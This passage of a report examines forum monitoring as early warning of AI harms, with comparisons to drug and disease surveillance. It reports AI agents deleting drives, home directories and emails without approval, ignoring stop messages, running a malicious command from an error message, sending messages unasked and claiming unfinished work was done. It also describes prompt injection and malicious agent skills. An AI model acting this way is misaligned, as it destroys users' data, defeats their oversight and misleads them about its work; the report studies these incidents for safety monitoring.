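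The number of people whom chatbots have made worse could therefore be almost anywhere between a few dozen known patients and a large fraction of OpenAI's figure. Without a better estimate, nobody can say when the harm became widespread, so nobody knows how much useful warning Østergaard's editorial or the Reddit alerts gave. Bergson and colleagues recommend that psychiatrists routinely ask patients about their use of AI. This would make future counts depend less on which doctors think to ask.

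## AI agent failures in a scan of a thousand subreddits

Dai and colleagues used PuLSE to follow chosen topics on a single subreddit. Rowe and colleagues at Google and the University of Edinburgh also wanted to find harms that nobody had thought to look for, so they collected complaints about AI from 1,000 subreddits and had a language model work out the categories.

The data run from January 2025 to June 2026, when many people first gave AI agents access to their computers. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks for its user, for example by running commands, editing files and sending messages. A chatbot's mistake is usually a bad answer that the user can ignore, but an agent can delete a folder before the user notices anything wrong.

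### From 5.7 million posts to 47 kinds of harm

The researchers started with 90 subreddits they knew contained complaints about AI. They labelled 124 posts by hand and used them to write a filtering prompt for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, a cheap Google model. They then ran the filter on a sample of posts from all active subreddits in May and June 2026, and picked the 1,000 subreddits with the highest share of posts about AI harm. After refining the filter further, they ran it on 5,754,505 posts from these subreddits and kept 574,761.

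Gemini summarised each of these posts and extracted short concepts from the summaries, such as "API token leaks". It then merged the resulting 1.6 million or so concepts in batches of 200, over two rounds, which left 43,000. The researchers gave it the 20,000 most common ones in a single prompt and asked for a two-level hierarchy, which produced 12 categories with 47 subcategories. The model then assigned every post to one or more of them. In a check of 60 posts, 89% of its labels were correct, though the two human judges initially agreed only 72% of the time.

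Keeping only the most common concepts is reasonable for mapping what people complain about, but less suited to early warning. A harm that only three people reported would probably be among the 23,000 concepts the researchers left out of the last step. Posts about it would still end up somewhere in the hierarchy, but the harm would not get its own category.

Forty-five percent of the posts express ordinary frustration with AI products. The category for autonomous agents and devices has 50,670 posts, but its largest subcategory covers smart devices and robots, including robotic vacuum cleaners. The most relevant subcategory, runaway agents, has 8,933 posts, or about 16 a day, which is few enough for one person to read.

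Two of the researchers checked the hierarchy for gaps by comparing it with a list of 24 AI risks that a group at MIT had compiled from the expert literature. They judged that it covered 13 fully and eight partly. For example, it includes cyberattacks but not weapons development. The three missing risks were the concentration of power, environmental harm, and the welfare and rights of AI systems. Some posts mentioned these subjects, but too few to produce a category. The Reddit hierarchy also has several entries that the MIT list lacks, including unfair treatment of gig workers by algorithms and grief over discontinued AI companions.

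The overlap is encouraging, but Gemini was probably trained on a good deal of expert writing about AI risk, so its categories are not fully independent of the experts' categories. The comparison also shows only that the categories exist, not that anyone could have spotted a new harm while it was still rare.

### How much did the filter miss?

Rowe and colleagues tested their filter on 50 posts it had flagged and 50 it had not. Thirty-five of the flagged posts were about AI harm, a precision of 70%. The filter missed one relevant post among the 50 unflagged ones, so it caught 35 of the 36 relevant posts in the sample, a recall of 97%.

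| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the full collection | 574,761 | 5,179,744 |
| Share about AI harm in the sample | 35 of 50 (70%) | 1 of 50 (2%) |
| Estimated posts about AI harm | 402,000 | 104,000 |

Recall is then 402,000 / (402,000 + 104,000), or about 80%.

Only one of the 50 unflagged posts checked was relevant, so the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from 0.05% to about 10.6%. The filter could therefore have missed anywhere from 2,600 to 550,000 posts, which would put recall between 42% and 99%. If the researchers checked 3,000 unflagged posts and again found that 2% were relevant, the range for recall would narrow to about 75% to 84%.

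Posts about the same problem tend to resemble one another, so the filter may miss them all for the same reason. For example, it excluded posts that did not explicitly mention an AI tool. If thieves stole passwords from people's agents and the victims posted only about strange charges on their accounts, the filter would probably miss every post. Low recall would matter less if the filter missed posts at random. Even with a recall of 42%, it would then have only about a 7% chance of missing all five of five independent reports of a new kind of failure.

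### What OpenClaw's users reported

OpenClaw is a free program that lets a language model carry out tasks on the user's computer. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version in November 2025. It was called Clawdbot for most of January 2026, was renamed Moltbot on 27 January, and became OpenClaw three days later. The user installs it, connects it to a model such as Claude, and sends it instructions through a chat app such as WhatsApp. Add-ons called skills let it do new tasks.

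Hobbyists began using OpenClaw in large numbers in late January. By the end of the month, Censys had found more than 21,000 copies visible from the public internet, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw's Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet*.

OpenClaw can access its owner's files, accounts and messages, which makes it both useful and risky. It also reads emails and web pages written by strangers. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in such text, hoping the agent will treat them as its owner's.

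In Rowe and colleagues' data, posts about agents, privacy and security rose steeply in early 2026, both in number and as a share of all complaints. One user returned to find that an agent had deleted their home directory, the folder that holds a person's files and settings. Another described a coding agent that hit an installation error and, as a "fix", ran a malicious command contained in the error message, which let a hacker into the computer. Others said an agent had reported finishing a job it had never done. Many of these users were upset that they could not tell what an agent had done, or could not stop it in time.

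In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) looked specifically for security problems with OpenClaw. They collected more than 25,000 posts from 13 related subreddits between January and July 2026 and screened them with two open-weight models. Both models flagged 1,218 posts, and human reviewers judged that 162 of those described a security concern, about 13% of the flagged posts and less than 1% of all the posts collected.

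One of these users connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram, and said it began sending Discord and Instagram messages without permission. Another left an agent running overnight, and it got stuck in a loop, using about two million tokens in six hours. Several posts were general warnings about what might go wrong. Akhond and colleagues treated all the posts as reports of concerns and did not try to confirm them.

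The researchers also checked 200 posts that neither model had flagged and found nothing relevant. Relevant posts are so rare that this check leaves a lot of room for error. If 1.5% of the unflagged posts were relevant, a sample of 200 would still contain none about one time in 20. That rate would mean the models missed roughly 350 relevant posts, more than twice as many as the study found.

### Did Reddit lead or follow?

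Reddit was slightly ahead on deleted files and behind on leaked credentials.

| Problem | Early public report | Later notice | Reddit's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Antigravity agent erases a drive | Reddit, after the incident on 27 November 2025 | Entry in a news-based monitor dated 30 November | At most three days ahead |
| Claude Code erases a home directory | Reddit, 8 December 2025 | A well-known blog, 9 December | One day ahead |
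| Exposed OpenClaw control panels | Security researcher, 25 January 2026 | Security company's alert, 27 January | Apparently behind |
| Malicious OpenClaw skills | Security researchers, 26 January to 1 February | Government advisory, 4 February | No known lead |
| OpenClaw deletes emails | X, 23 February 2026 | Press, the same day | Played no known part |

Both coding agents ran delete commands that covered far more than the task required. Antigravity was supposed to clear a project's temporary files, but it deleted everything on the user's D: drive without asking for confirmation. PiunikaWeb (2025) covered the Reddit post on 2 December. Claude Code was supposed to tidy an old repository, but its command to delete three folders also included, by mistake, the symbol for the user's whole home directory. Docker, which sells software for confining such agents, says the Reddit post received more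 than 1,500 upvotes within hours. Willison (2025) quoted the faulty command on his blog the next day. Someone watching Reddit could therefore have learned of both accidents only a few days early.

The main news about leaks came from people testing OpenClaw's security. MITRE (2026), an American nonprofit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, dates the discovery of hundreds of exposed control panels to 25 January. Constantinescu (2026) warned the public two days later in *Moltbot security alert exposed Clawdbot control panels risk credential leaks*. Jamieson O'Reilly, one of the first researchers to raise the problem, had examined some of the exposed copies by hand. In *Deploying Moltbot (Formerly Clawdbot)*, Tsai (2026) quotes him as saying that eight let anyone run commands and read the settings.

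One Reddit post in Akhond and colleagues' study mentions "900+ exposed Clawdbot gateways". *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) reports almost the same number from internet-wide scans, so the user was probably repeating the news. Either Akhond and colleagues' collection or Rowe and colleagues' may contain an earlier first-hand report of a leak, but the posts that Akhond and colleagues quote have no dates, and Rowe and colleagues show the growth in complaints about agents only by month.

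Researchers also found the malicious skills, and on 26 January they demonstrated that a skill could contain hidden instructions to run harmful code. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reported on 4 February that more than 230 harmful skills had turned up within a week, many disguised as tools for trading cryptocurrency or managing social media. Another flaw let a malicious web page take over a user's copy of OpenClaw. The developers fixed it in late January, before its public disclosure on 3 February, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*.

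The difference makes sense because users notice a missing folder or a large bill at once, while a stolen password may go unnoticed for months. Reddit is likely to be better at revealing accidents than thefts. Scanning the internet or inspecting the skills is a more direct way to find thefts and does not depend on victims noticing them.

The deletions were also a useful warning about what came next. The press reported them quickly, so the lead time was tiny, but the Claude Code post appeared about seven weeks before OpenClaw surged in popularity. In December, an analyst could have pointed out that agents were running destructive commands on home computers without asking, and that the next popular agent might do the same. Developers had time to limit agents to one folder or require approval before a deletion. Nobody could have known that OpenClaw would be next, but the advice would have applied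 to any agent.

The February case shows that asking the agent to wait is not enough. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had told OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete but not to act until she said so. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the conversation outgrew the model's context window, and the agent had to condense the earlier part. Yue said it lost her instruction in the process (Willison, 2026). It ignored several messages telling it to stop, and she had to run to the computer to end it.

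Accounts differ on how much the agent deleted. Goldman (2026) writes that it deleted her entire inbox, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) mentions hundreds of emails. Either way, the program needs to block deletions until the owner approves them, so that the safeguard doesn't depend on the model's memory. Akhond and colleagues report that OpenClaw's developers later added a screen that shows pending actions and requires approval.

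### Grief over discontinued companions

The scan has stronger evidence of advance warning in another category, grief over AI companions. Rowe and colleagues found 8,477 posts, or 1.5% of the total, from people grieving because a company had withdrawn or changed an AI companion. More than half appeared on three subreddits, which cover ChatGPT, complaints about ChatGPT, and Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters.

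The posts came in bursts. The first big one followed the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, when OpenAI temporarily withdrew GPT-4o, and the second came in February 2026, when OpenAI retired it for good. Smaller bursts followed Character.AI's restrictions on under-18s in October 2025 and its removal of older models the next spring. Some people wrote as if they were bereaved. Others denied wanting an AI friend and said they only missed the old model's tone.

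OpenAI could learn little from the first burst that the press and its own customers were not already saying. But the burst gave the company, and others with similar products, about six months' notice that a permanent withdrawal would upset people. They could have used the time to plan a gradual withdrawal or let people save their conversations, both of which Rowe and colleagues recommend. Grief over a withdrawal is also unusually easy to monitor this way, because the company chooses the date and the people affected tend to talk about it.

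### What the scan leaves out

Rowe and colleagues' data did not include comments, which was probably a serious loss in the case of OpenClaw. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, collected 38,753 posts and 1,061,555 comments about it in under three months, or about 27 comments per post. Someone whose agent has deleted a folder may reply to an existing thread instead of starting a new one. An analyst would need those replies saying "this happened to me too" to see that an accident was part of a pattern.

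The scan also dropped posts of fewer than 50 words, which would exclude a short, panicked request for help. It left out subreddits with fewer than 60 usable posts in May and June 2026, and a new forum for a new tool could easily be that small in its first weeks.

The researchers did not systematically test the method in languages other than English. OpenClaw was popular in China, where the government restricted its use in banks and state agencies in March 2026, but a scan of Reddit would reveal little about what Chinese users experienced.

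More than 70% of the posts describe harm to the poster, so the scan is weak evidence about harm to anyone else. O'Reilly told Krebs on Security (2026) that an intruder who got into an exposed copy of OpenClaw could read months of private messages. Many of those messages would come from the owner's friends and colleagues who had never installed OpenClaw and might never hear about the leak.

The method is also poorly suited to rare catastrophes. It finds harms by how often people mention them, and a serious attack with AI might not be preceded by minor ones that Reddit users would complain about. Rowe and colleagues recommend using expert lists of risks alongside the scan, which seems right because experts can consider a danger before it has harmed anyone.

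### From months to days?

Rowe and colleagues conclude that their method "compresses harm-detection timelines from months to days", but they did not run it live, so this is a claim about what it could do. The grief posts appeared within days of each change, but the researchers already knew when the changes had happened.

Whether a Reddit scan saves "months" depends on what it is compared with. The AI Incident Database, which people compile by hand, created its entry on the Antigravity deletion 121 days after the event (AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* (2026)) and its entry on Yue's emails after 115 days (AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026)). The OECD's automated news monitor gives dates within three days of both events (OECD's *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025) and its entry on Yue), although these may be the dates of the news stories rather than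 the entries. A Reddit scan would therefore save months over a slow database, but only a few days over a fast one when the press covers the incident. It could save more time on problems that never become news.

The reconstruction also used information that a monitor would not have had in January 2026. The researchers chose the subreddits from posts written in May and June 2026, and built the categories from all 18 months of data. Unlike PuLSE, the paper sets no rule for when a rise in posts should trigger an alert, so there is no alert date from which to measure a lead time.

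Cost would not prevent a live trial. The language model cost $3,515 in total, or less than $200 per month of posts, though this excludes the researchers' time and access to the data. A fair test would fix the subreddits and categories using posts up to the end of December 2025, then process January's posts a day at a time. The researchers would record when complaints about agents first stood out, and how many subjects that stood out as much were false alarms. They may have already done part of this work, since their list of costs includes a run on 12 months of posts, but the paper does not compare that run's results with those from the full 18 months.

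## How early-warning systems use online forums in drug policy, cybersecurity and AI

The scan of a thousand subreddits produced a long list of complaints about AI, but no agency was set up to receive it, and nobody was responsible for checking whether individual complaints were true. Drug agencies and health departments have worked on both problems for decades, and some now also read Reddit. Their experience shows what forums can add to a warning system and what must come from other sources.

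### Scanning as a procedure

Horizon scanning is the organised search for early signs of change that may matter to policy. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), the UK Government Office for Science's manual for civil servants, divides the work into five steps: recruit the scanners, choose sources, gather findings in a common format, analyse them and write up the results. Each scanner submits about a page a week on one development and why it might matter, so ten people produce about 60 pages in six weeks. Scanners use an accompanying template, *Horizon Scanning* (2024), to score the potential impact and the certainty of the outcome from 1 to 5. The team then places each development on a grid of likelihood against impact and picks perhaps four to eight for its report.

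The manual tells scanners to go back to original sources, but it has no separate step for checking whether a report is true. That omission matters a great deal when the report is a rumour about last night, though it matters little for a trend that will take ten years to unfold. CDC's *Internet Event-Based Surveillance Training Module*, which teaches health officials to look for outbreaks online, is stricter. It treats an unconfirmed report as a "signal". Analysts first screen out duplicates and trivial items (triage), then verify the rest by contacting the original source, finding other sources or investigating on the spot.

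Together, the two guides give a procedure that would also suit AI. In the invented case of the voice-cloning tool that someone uses to defraud grandparents, a monitoring team would do the following:

1. Collect posts about cloned voices from an agreed list of subreddits every day, and save each one with its date.
2. Filter out duplicates, jokes and tools that everyone already knows about.
3. Verify what remains, by asking the poster for details, looking for a second victim and trying the tool on a colleague's voice with permission.
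4. Judge how much harm the fraud could do, and how soon.
5. Escalate the case to the banks' fraud teams, which have agreed in advance to take such calls.
6. Review the outcome some months later, including any frauds that the banks saw and the team missed.

A team could easily drop a good signal at the fourth step. GO-Science gives no priority to developments that seem both unlikely and minor, though it tells scanners to keep unlikely ones that could have a large impact. In February 2018, a sensible official might have placed face-swapped pornography in the no-priority category, and would have needed to reassess it by 2021.

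In *Horizon scanning*, a guide for European environment agencies, Schindler and Guadarrama Baena (2023) list forums among the places to look. They advise starting at least ten years in the future, which suits environmental policy but wouldn't help with a jailbreak that spreads in 23 days. They also warn that hindsight bias, the feeling of having known something all along, makes looking ahead seem pointless. Hindsight selection, by contrast, makes a source look better than it was. A team that doesn't log its alerts could make either mistake.

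### From a seized powder to a European alert

The European Union has run an early-warning system for new drugs since 1997. It covers substances that the UN drug conventions do not control but that may be as dangerous as those they do. Laboratories detect most of these substances when they analyse police or customs seizures, according to *The EU Early Warning System on new psychoactive substances (NPS)*, a page from the EU's drugs agency (EUDA).

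The country's early-warning system then sends the agency the chemical data and the circumstances of the seizure. If the agency confirms that the substance is new, it formally notifies the whole network, which includes 29 national systems, the police agency Europol, the European Medicines Agency and the European Commission. Laboratories elsewhere can then add the substance to their screening. They often could not have identified it before, because nobody sells a reference sample of a drug that has only just appeared. The chemical data in the notification partly make up for the missing sample. If there are signs of harm, the agency can warn the public or write an initial report, after which the Commission may ask for a full risk assessment.

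The system is reliable but not always quick. Swedish customs seized about 100 grams of the stimulant 2-MMC in Stockholm on 14 March 2014, and the agency notified the network 55 days later, on 8 May. According to EUDA, seizure records suggest the drug had been on the European market since 2013. In principle, buyers could have been discussing it online for months.

The EU's early-warning system for drugs also has a manageable workload. EUDA's *The EU Early Warning System monitors 1000 NPS* reports 47 new substances in 2024, or about one a week. Hugging Face receives about 4,000 new models a day, so an AI agency could not investigate every upload this way and would have to filter much more heavily.

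### What drug users noticed first

Móró and Rácz (2013), in *Online drug user-led harm reduction in Hungary*, describe Daath, a website where people interested in psychedelic drugs have exchanged information since 2001. It had more than 8,000 registered members and about 1,200 visitors a day. Members reported bad reactions to ecstasy pills that turned out to contain another drug, mCPP. They also reported cannabis mixed with fine quartz sand, which damaged people's lungs, and a change in the drugs nightclub customers were taking. All of this appeared on Daath before the media reported it.

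Members also noticed that herbal smoking mixtures sold as "Spice" felt like cannabis, long before laboratories found synthetic cannabinoids in them. This is the most persuasive example, because the members could not have got the idea from a laboratory report. They knew from experience that the mixtures contained something active, but only chemists could identify it.

Móró and Rácz give no dates for the posts, the news reports or the laboratory results, so readers cannot calculate a lead time. Their account is based on ten years of participating in the community and observing it. It lists successes but does not count false warnings, which a forum where people discuss every unpleasant experience with a pill must have produced.

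Daath's database of ecstasy pills shows why laboratory confirmation matters. It held 2,708 short reports on 889 kinds of pill, and classed 66% of the pills as having effects like those of MDMA, the drug that ecstasy is supposed to contain. Yet only 1.4% of the ecstasy pills that Hungarian authorities seized in 2009 contained MDMA and nothing else. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different pills and years, and some of the seized pills may have contained MDMA mixed with something else. But a user who felt the expected effect could not tell what else was in the pill, and the next batch might look identical and contain something different. The cheap chemical test that people use at parties can rule out MDMA but cannot prove that a pill is pure, because the reagent turns purple-black on contact with MDMA and with some other drugs.

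Daath had difficulty getting approved as a partner in Hungary's official early-warning network. In the meantime it issued alerts to its own members, some of whom said they had thrown a suspect pill away or taken it back to the dealer. Members could act without waiting for a risk assessment or a new law, so even a few hours' warning was useful to them.

### Nitazenes on 80 subreddits

In the United States, the National Drug Early Warning System (NDEWS) follows drug-related keywords on about 80 subreddits. The drugs it has tracked include nitazenes, synthetic opioids that are at least as strong as fentanyl and in some cases perhaps 40 times stronger. *Insights About Nitazene Use From Self-reported Experiences on Reddit* (Sompalle, Perrone and colleagues, 2026) draws on 31,638 mentions of nitazenes from January 2019 to October 2025. The average rose from 197 mentions a month in 2019–2021 to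 584 in 2022–2024.

The US National Drug Early Warning System (NDEWS) found that mentions of nitazenes on Reddit increased between 2023 and 2024. By then the drugs had been in the country for at least four years, so the Reddit posts did not reveal their existence. The monthly figures are raw counts, so part of the increase may reflect Reddit's growth.

The posts were more useful for learning how people used the drugs. Some posters chose nitazenes because they were stronger or cheaper, or because an employer's drug test would not detect them, whereas officials had mostly inferred that people took them by accident, in contaminated heroin or fentanyl. Others reported a burning sensation in their veins after injecting. Sompalle and colleagues based these findings on a close reading of 293 mentions, and some of the more specific findings rest on only two or four posts. They also had a language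 model sort all 31,638 mentions by theme, with an average precision of 0.58 and recall of 0.65. That is accurate enough for a rough picture of what people discuss, but not for raising an alert about a single post.

Standard drug screens do not detect nitazenes, so a hospital that relies on them may not learn that a nitazene caused an overdose, and the case will be missing from counts of nitazene overdoses. A rise in forum posts about a drug can prompt a laboratory to test for it when it would otherwise miss it. Forum users also need laboratories to identify what they buy. One user could describe a pill only as containing a nitazene "according to the vendor".

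### When a crawler finds more drugs than the authorities

Software can collect drug names from forums much faster than chemists can identify samples. For *Novel Synthetic Opioids (NSOs) and Their Evolving Crisis* (2025), Deligianni, Arillotta and colleagues ran a web crawler called NPSfinder over drug forums and similar sites in 2017–2019 and 2023. They report finding 446 opioids, 252 of which were missing from the official and scientific lists they checked, and interpret this as evidence that the crawler finds threats early.

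Some of the 252 substances may be early finds, but a name on a forum shows only that somebody mentioned the substance. That person may have read about it in an old chemistry paper or been planning to make it. Deligianni and colleagues leave the comparison with toxicology and deaths to future work, so they cannot say how many of the substances were ever sold. A substance that the crawler found in 2018 and that was still on no official list years later could just as easily be a false alarm as an early find.

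The paper's breakdown also suggests that the crawler missed many listed opioids. It shows that the crawler found 369 opioids, not 446, and that another 77 appeared only on the lists of two UN bodies. On those figures, the crawler found 117 of the 194 opioids that were already on an official list, a recall of about 60%. That is respectable for a program that only reads websites, but an agency that relied on it alone would have missed the other 40%.

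### Testing Reddit against overdose deaths

The most careful test of forum data in drug policy concerns drugs that were already well known. *Monitoring the opioid epidemic via social media discussions* (Smith, Lavertu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether mentions of opioids on Reddit could help estimate overdose deaths, which the US government reports months late.

Reddit does not publish its users' locations, so the researchers looked for people who had posted in the subreddit of exactly one place, such as r/Philadelphia, and assumed they lived there. This gave them 1,689,039 people in 46 states, who wrote about 1.7 billion comments between 2009 and 2022. The researchers searched the comments for the names of opioids, including slang and common misspellings, and divided the number of matches by the total number of comments so that Reddit's growth would not look like growth in drug use.

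They then compared the mentions with official death rates. Two series that both rise for years will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated, so the researchers also compared month-to-month changes. They left out 2020 and 2021.

| Type of opioid | Correlation with death rates | Correlation after removing the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, such as fentanyl | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Heroin | 0.71 | 0.60 |
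| Natural and semi-synthetic, such as oxycodone | 0.62 | 0.25 |

Reddit discussion of fentanyl and heroin matched deaths most closely with no time lag, so discussion rose at about the same time as deaths, not before. Only discussion of the third group seemed to rise earlier than deaths, by five months, and that correlation was the weakest.

Reddit can still provide a warning, because its data are available sooner than death figures. To estimate deaths in January, the researchers assumed that an official would have death figures up to the previous July and Reddit comments up to December. They gave one statistical model only the death figures and another both sources. For synthetic opioids, adding Reddit reduced the average error by 14%, from 0.0287 to 0.0246 deaths per 10,000 people. In a country of about 330 million people, the error would fall from roughly 950 deaths a month to 810, which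 is still large. For the other two types of opioid, Reddit did not significantly improve the estimates.

The method failed during the COVID-19 pandemic, when overdose deaths accelerated but opioids' share of Reddit comments levelled off or fell. People were writing more about opioids than before, but comments on other subjects grew faster. Dividing by all comments, which had corrected for Reddit's growth in normal years, therefore hid the increase.

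Smith and colleagues count any mention of a drug, whether the writer uses it, fears it or has read about it in the news. They hope such a system could help officials send naloxone, the antidote to opioids, to the right places. However, the forecasts covered only the whole country, so they did not test whether Reddit posts could show which cities needed it. The researchers also searched for drugs whose names they already knew. The study is good evidence that forums can help officials track a known problem, but provides little evidence on whether they can reveal a new one. Some drug users have also talked of moving their discussions to private chat, which would weaken the method further.

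### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, an earlier system launched in 2008, had the same weakness on a larger scale. It used the number of flu-related searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like symptoms. Its estimates took about a day, while the official figures took a week or two. Google's engineers had compared 50 million common search terms with past official figures and kept the 45 that matched best.

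The system underestimated the first wave of swine flu in spring 2009, which came outside the usual season. Google revised the method, but in the winter of 2012–13 its estimates were about twice the official figures. In a 2014 article in *Science*, the political scientist David Lazer and three colleagues showed that the estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011.

One reason was that the engineers chose the terms from 50 million candidates to match only about 1,100 official figures, so many terms fitted by chance or because they were popular in winter. The engineers had to remove searches about high-school basketball by hand. Google also changed its search engine to suggest more health-related searches, which increased their number without any rise in illness. News about a bad flu season may have led worried but healthy people to search more.

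Lazer and colleagues found that official figures three weeks old predicted current flu levels better than Google's system did, and that combining the two sources worked better than using either alone. Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015. Smith and colleagues took the safer approach of combining sources from the start, adding Reddit data to the official figures and measuring how much it helped. This would be harder for an AI monitor that counts posts, because most AI harms have no official figures that could be used to correct the counts.

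### Predicting which software flaws attackers will use

Computer security has something closer to an official figure for checking predictions. Researchers publish tens of thousands of software flaws a year, and attackers use only a few per cent of them. Security companies can often see the attacks on their customers' networks, so researchers can check within months whether attackers used a particular flaw as predicted.

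In 2015 Carl Sabottke and colleagues at the University of Maryland showed that posts on Twitter could help predict which software flaws attackers were using, typically about two days before the flaws appeared in existing records. Two years later, Mohammed Almukaynizi and colleagues built a model that combined several sources, including discussions among security researchers and on criminal forums. It caught 90% of the flaws that attackers went on to use and wrongly flagged 13% of the others.

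Even with those figures, most of the flaws the model flags would be false alarms, because attackers use few of the flaws that are published. If they use 20 of every 1,000, the model would catch 18 of them and wrongly flag about 127 of the other 980, so its precision would be about 12%. A company with one team to install updates would still benefit, because the team could start with 145 flaws instead of 1,000. The list would be far less useful to somebody deciding whether to shut down a hospital's computers.

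Prediction is also only part of the system. In November 2021 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, began publishing a catalogue of security flaws and ordered civilian federal agencies to fix each one by a set date. A forum post might lead an analyst to suspect a flaw, but CISA lists a flaw only when it has evidence of real attacks.

### Ransomware in hospitals

Ransomware is software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. American hospitals seldom say much about such attacks, partly for fear of lawsuits, so Kweon, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Something to Talk About*, turned to Facebook and Reddit for information. They listed 938 known attacks on American healthcare organisations from 2018 to 2024, collected posts from hospitals' official Facebook pages and searched Reddit for hospital names.

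They found posts about 212 of the attacks, or 23%. The median delay from the attack to a post was 2.4 days on Facebook and 29 days on Reddit. The Facebook posts mostly came from hospitals telling patients which services were down, so the victims already knew about the attacks. A nearby hospital might still benefit from reading one, since it may suddenly have to take in diverted ambulances, but a post that appears after 29 days is largely too late for that. Reddit discussions lasted longer, at 45 days on average, and said more about how the attacks harmed patients and staff.

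These delays do not show how quickly a monitor would have discovered the attacks. Kweon and colleagues started with attacks whose dates they knew and kept only posts from the following 90 days on Facebook or 150 days on Reddit. Someone watching live would not have had those dates to narrow the search.

Their filtering figures give an idea of how much harder monitoring would be live, without known attack dates to exclude most of the irrelevant posts. On a test set with equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant posts, the Facebook keywords had a precision of 78%. On the hospitals' real pages, the same keywords found 8,331 posts, but only 309 (4%) fell within 90 days of a known attack on that hospital. Some of the others may have concerned attacks missing from the list, but most were presumably about ordinary computer failures or general advice.

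For Reddit, the researchers added a language model as a final check. It accepted none of 500 unrelated posts, but recognised only 119 of 448 relevant ones, including 28 that it classed as general outages. This filter was reasonable for a study that needed clean examples, but a warning system that used it would miss about three-quarters of the relevant posts.

### Who watches AI, and what they can do

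The two main public records of AI incidents rely largely on the news. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers press articles automatically and has more than 17,000 entries. The AI Incident Database has more than 1,600, which its editors compile from submissions that usually cite press reports. Both are useful for finding out what has already happened, but press coverage is one form of recognition, so a record built from it can hardly ever give a positive lead time. Neither organisation can order a company to do anything.

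The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, has been allowed since 2014 to search for material instead of waiting for the public to report it. Looking at such images would normally be a crime, so an agreement between British police and prosecutors protects its analysts. In October 2023 the foundation reported finding 20,254 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in a month. Its analysts examined the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be illegal and judged that 2,978 of them were.

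This is the closest AI equivalent to a drug laboratory's confirmation. Trained people apply a legal definition to each image, and an ordinary researcher could not lawfully repeat the work. The foundation then gives companies the hashes of illegal images so that they can recognise copies, much as chemical data from one laboratory let others find the same drug. It can ask a website to remove an image and can tell the police, but it cannot compel anyone to act. The British government did not announce that it would ban AI tools designed to make such images until February 2025, 16 months after the report.

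Under the European Union's AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a formal warning, called a qualified alert, if it suspects that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete risk at European level. The panel has no power over the developer, but the Commission can demand documents, have the model tested, and require the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026.

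These powers fit large companies much better than hobbyists. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses at least a third as much computing power as the original training. Removing a model's safety training at home uses a tiny fraction of that. An order to withdraw an open-weight model would also leave existing copies in circulation.

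Several governments also have institutes that test AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal powers over developers, so it depends on companies agreeing to give it access. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tests models under voluntary agreements. Either could check a claim from a forum, but neither can stop a release by itself. Other parts of government sometimes can, as when American officials restricted access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

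The moderators of model hubs can act fastest because they can delete files from their own sites without anyone's permission, but they don't always act quickly. Civitai deleted its models of real people at short notice, but Hugging Face took months to remove some of the copies. EU law requires websites that host users' content to let people report illegal material and to prioritise reports from officially approved organisations. This helps with illegal images but not with most language models whose safeguards have been removed, since those models are generally legal.

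| Who | Main source of information | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor and AI Incident Database | News reports | Publish an entry |
| Internet Watch Foundation | Public reports and its own searches | Ask websites to remove images, share hashes, inform the police |
| EU scientific panel | Its members' own evidence | Send an alert to the Commission, which can restrict a model |
| British and American AI institutes | Tests that developers agree to | Advise developers and government |
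| Hugging Face and Civitai | Users' reports and their own checks | Delete files from their own site |

### A test, a duty to report and somebody to tell

A chemist in Stockholm who identifies a new drug knows which national office to tell, and that office knows what to send to the EU's agency. Similarly, countries must notify the World Health Organization of disease events that could become international emergencies, and WHO's *Alert and response* describes WHO's duty to assess them and share the information with other countries. Somebody who notices a worrying new use of AI on Discord has no such route for reporting it. PuLSE, which watches posts about ChatGPT, has a clear rule for when to raise an alert, but nobody is obliged to read its alerts.

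AI monitoring has tests that can confirm at least some claims. Researchers can try a prompting trick on a set of problems, count how many harmful requests an "uncensored" model answers, or identify a renamed file by its hash. These tests are often quicker than chemical analysis of drugs. But AI monitoring lacks a laboratory dedicated to running them on each week's new finds and publishing the results in a form others can use.

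Other claims are much harder to test, such as whether a model with its safeguards removed wrote a phishing email or whether a chatbot caused a patient's delusions. Monitoring medicines for side effects may be a better comparison for harms like these. Doctors report suspected cases, and statisticians look for patterns that no single case could show.

New laws are starting to require AI developers to report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report them to the Commission's AI Office. A California law in force since January 2026 gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, will allow 72 hours.

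These duties apply to companies, which mostly learn about incidents from their own systems. California's law also requires the Office of Emergency Services to give the public a way to report incidents, so a person who finds something alarming on a forum can now alert a state agency there. But the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly, focusing on catastrophes and loss of control over a model. The sexual deepfakes, the deleted home directories and the grief over GPT-4o, which all appeared early on forums, would almost certainly not qualify. A monitor still has to persuade a hub, a company or a journalist to take an interest in such cases.

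## The ethics of watching these communities

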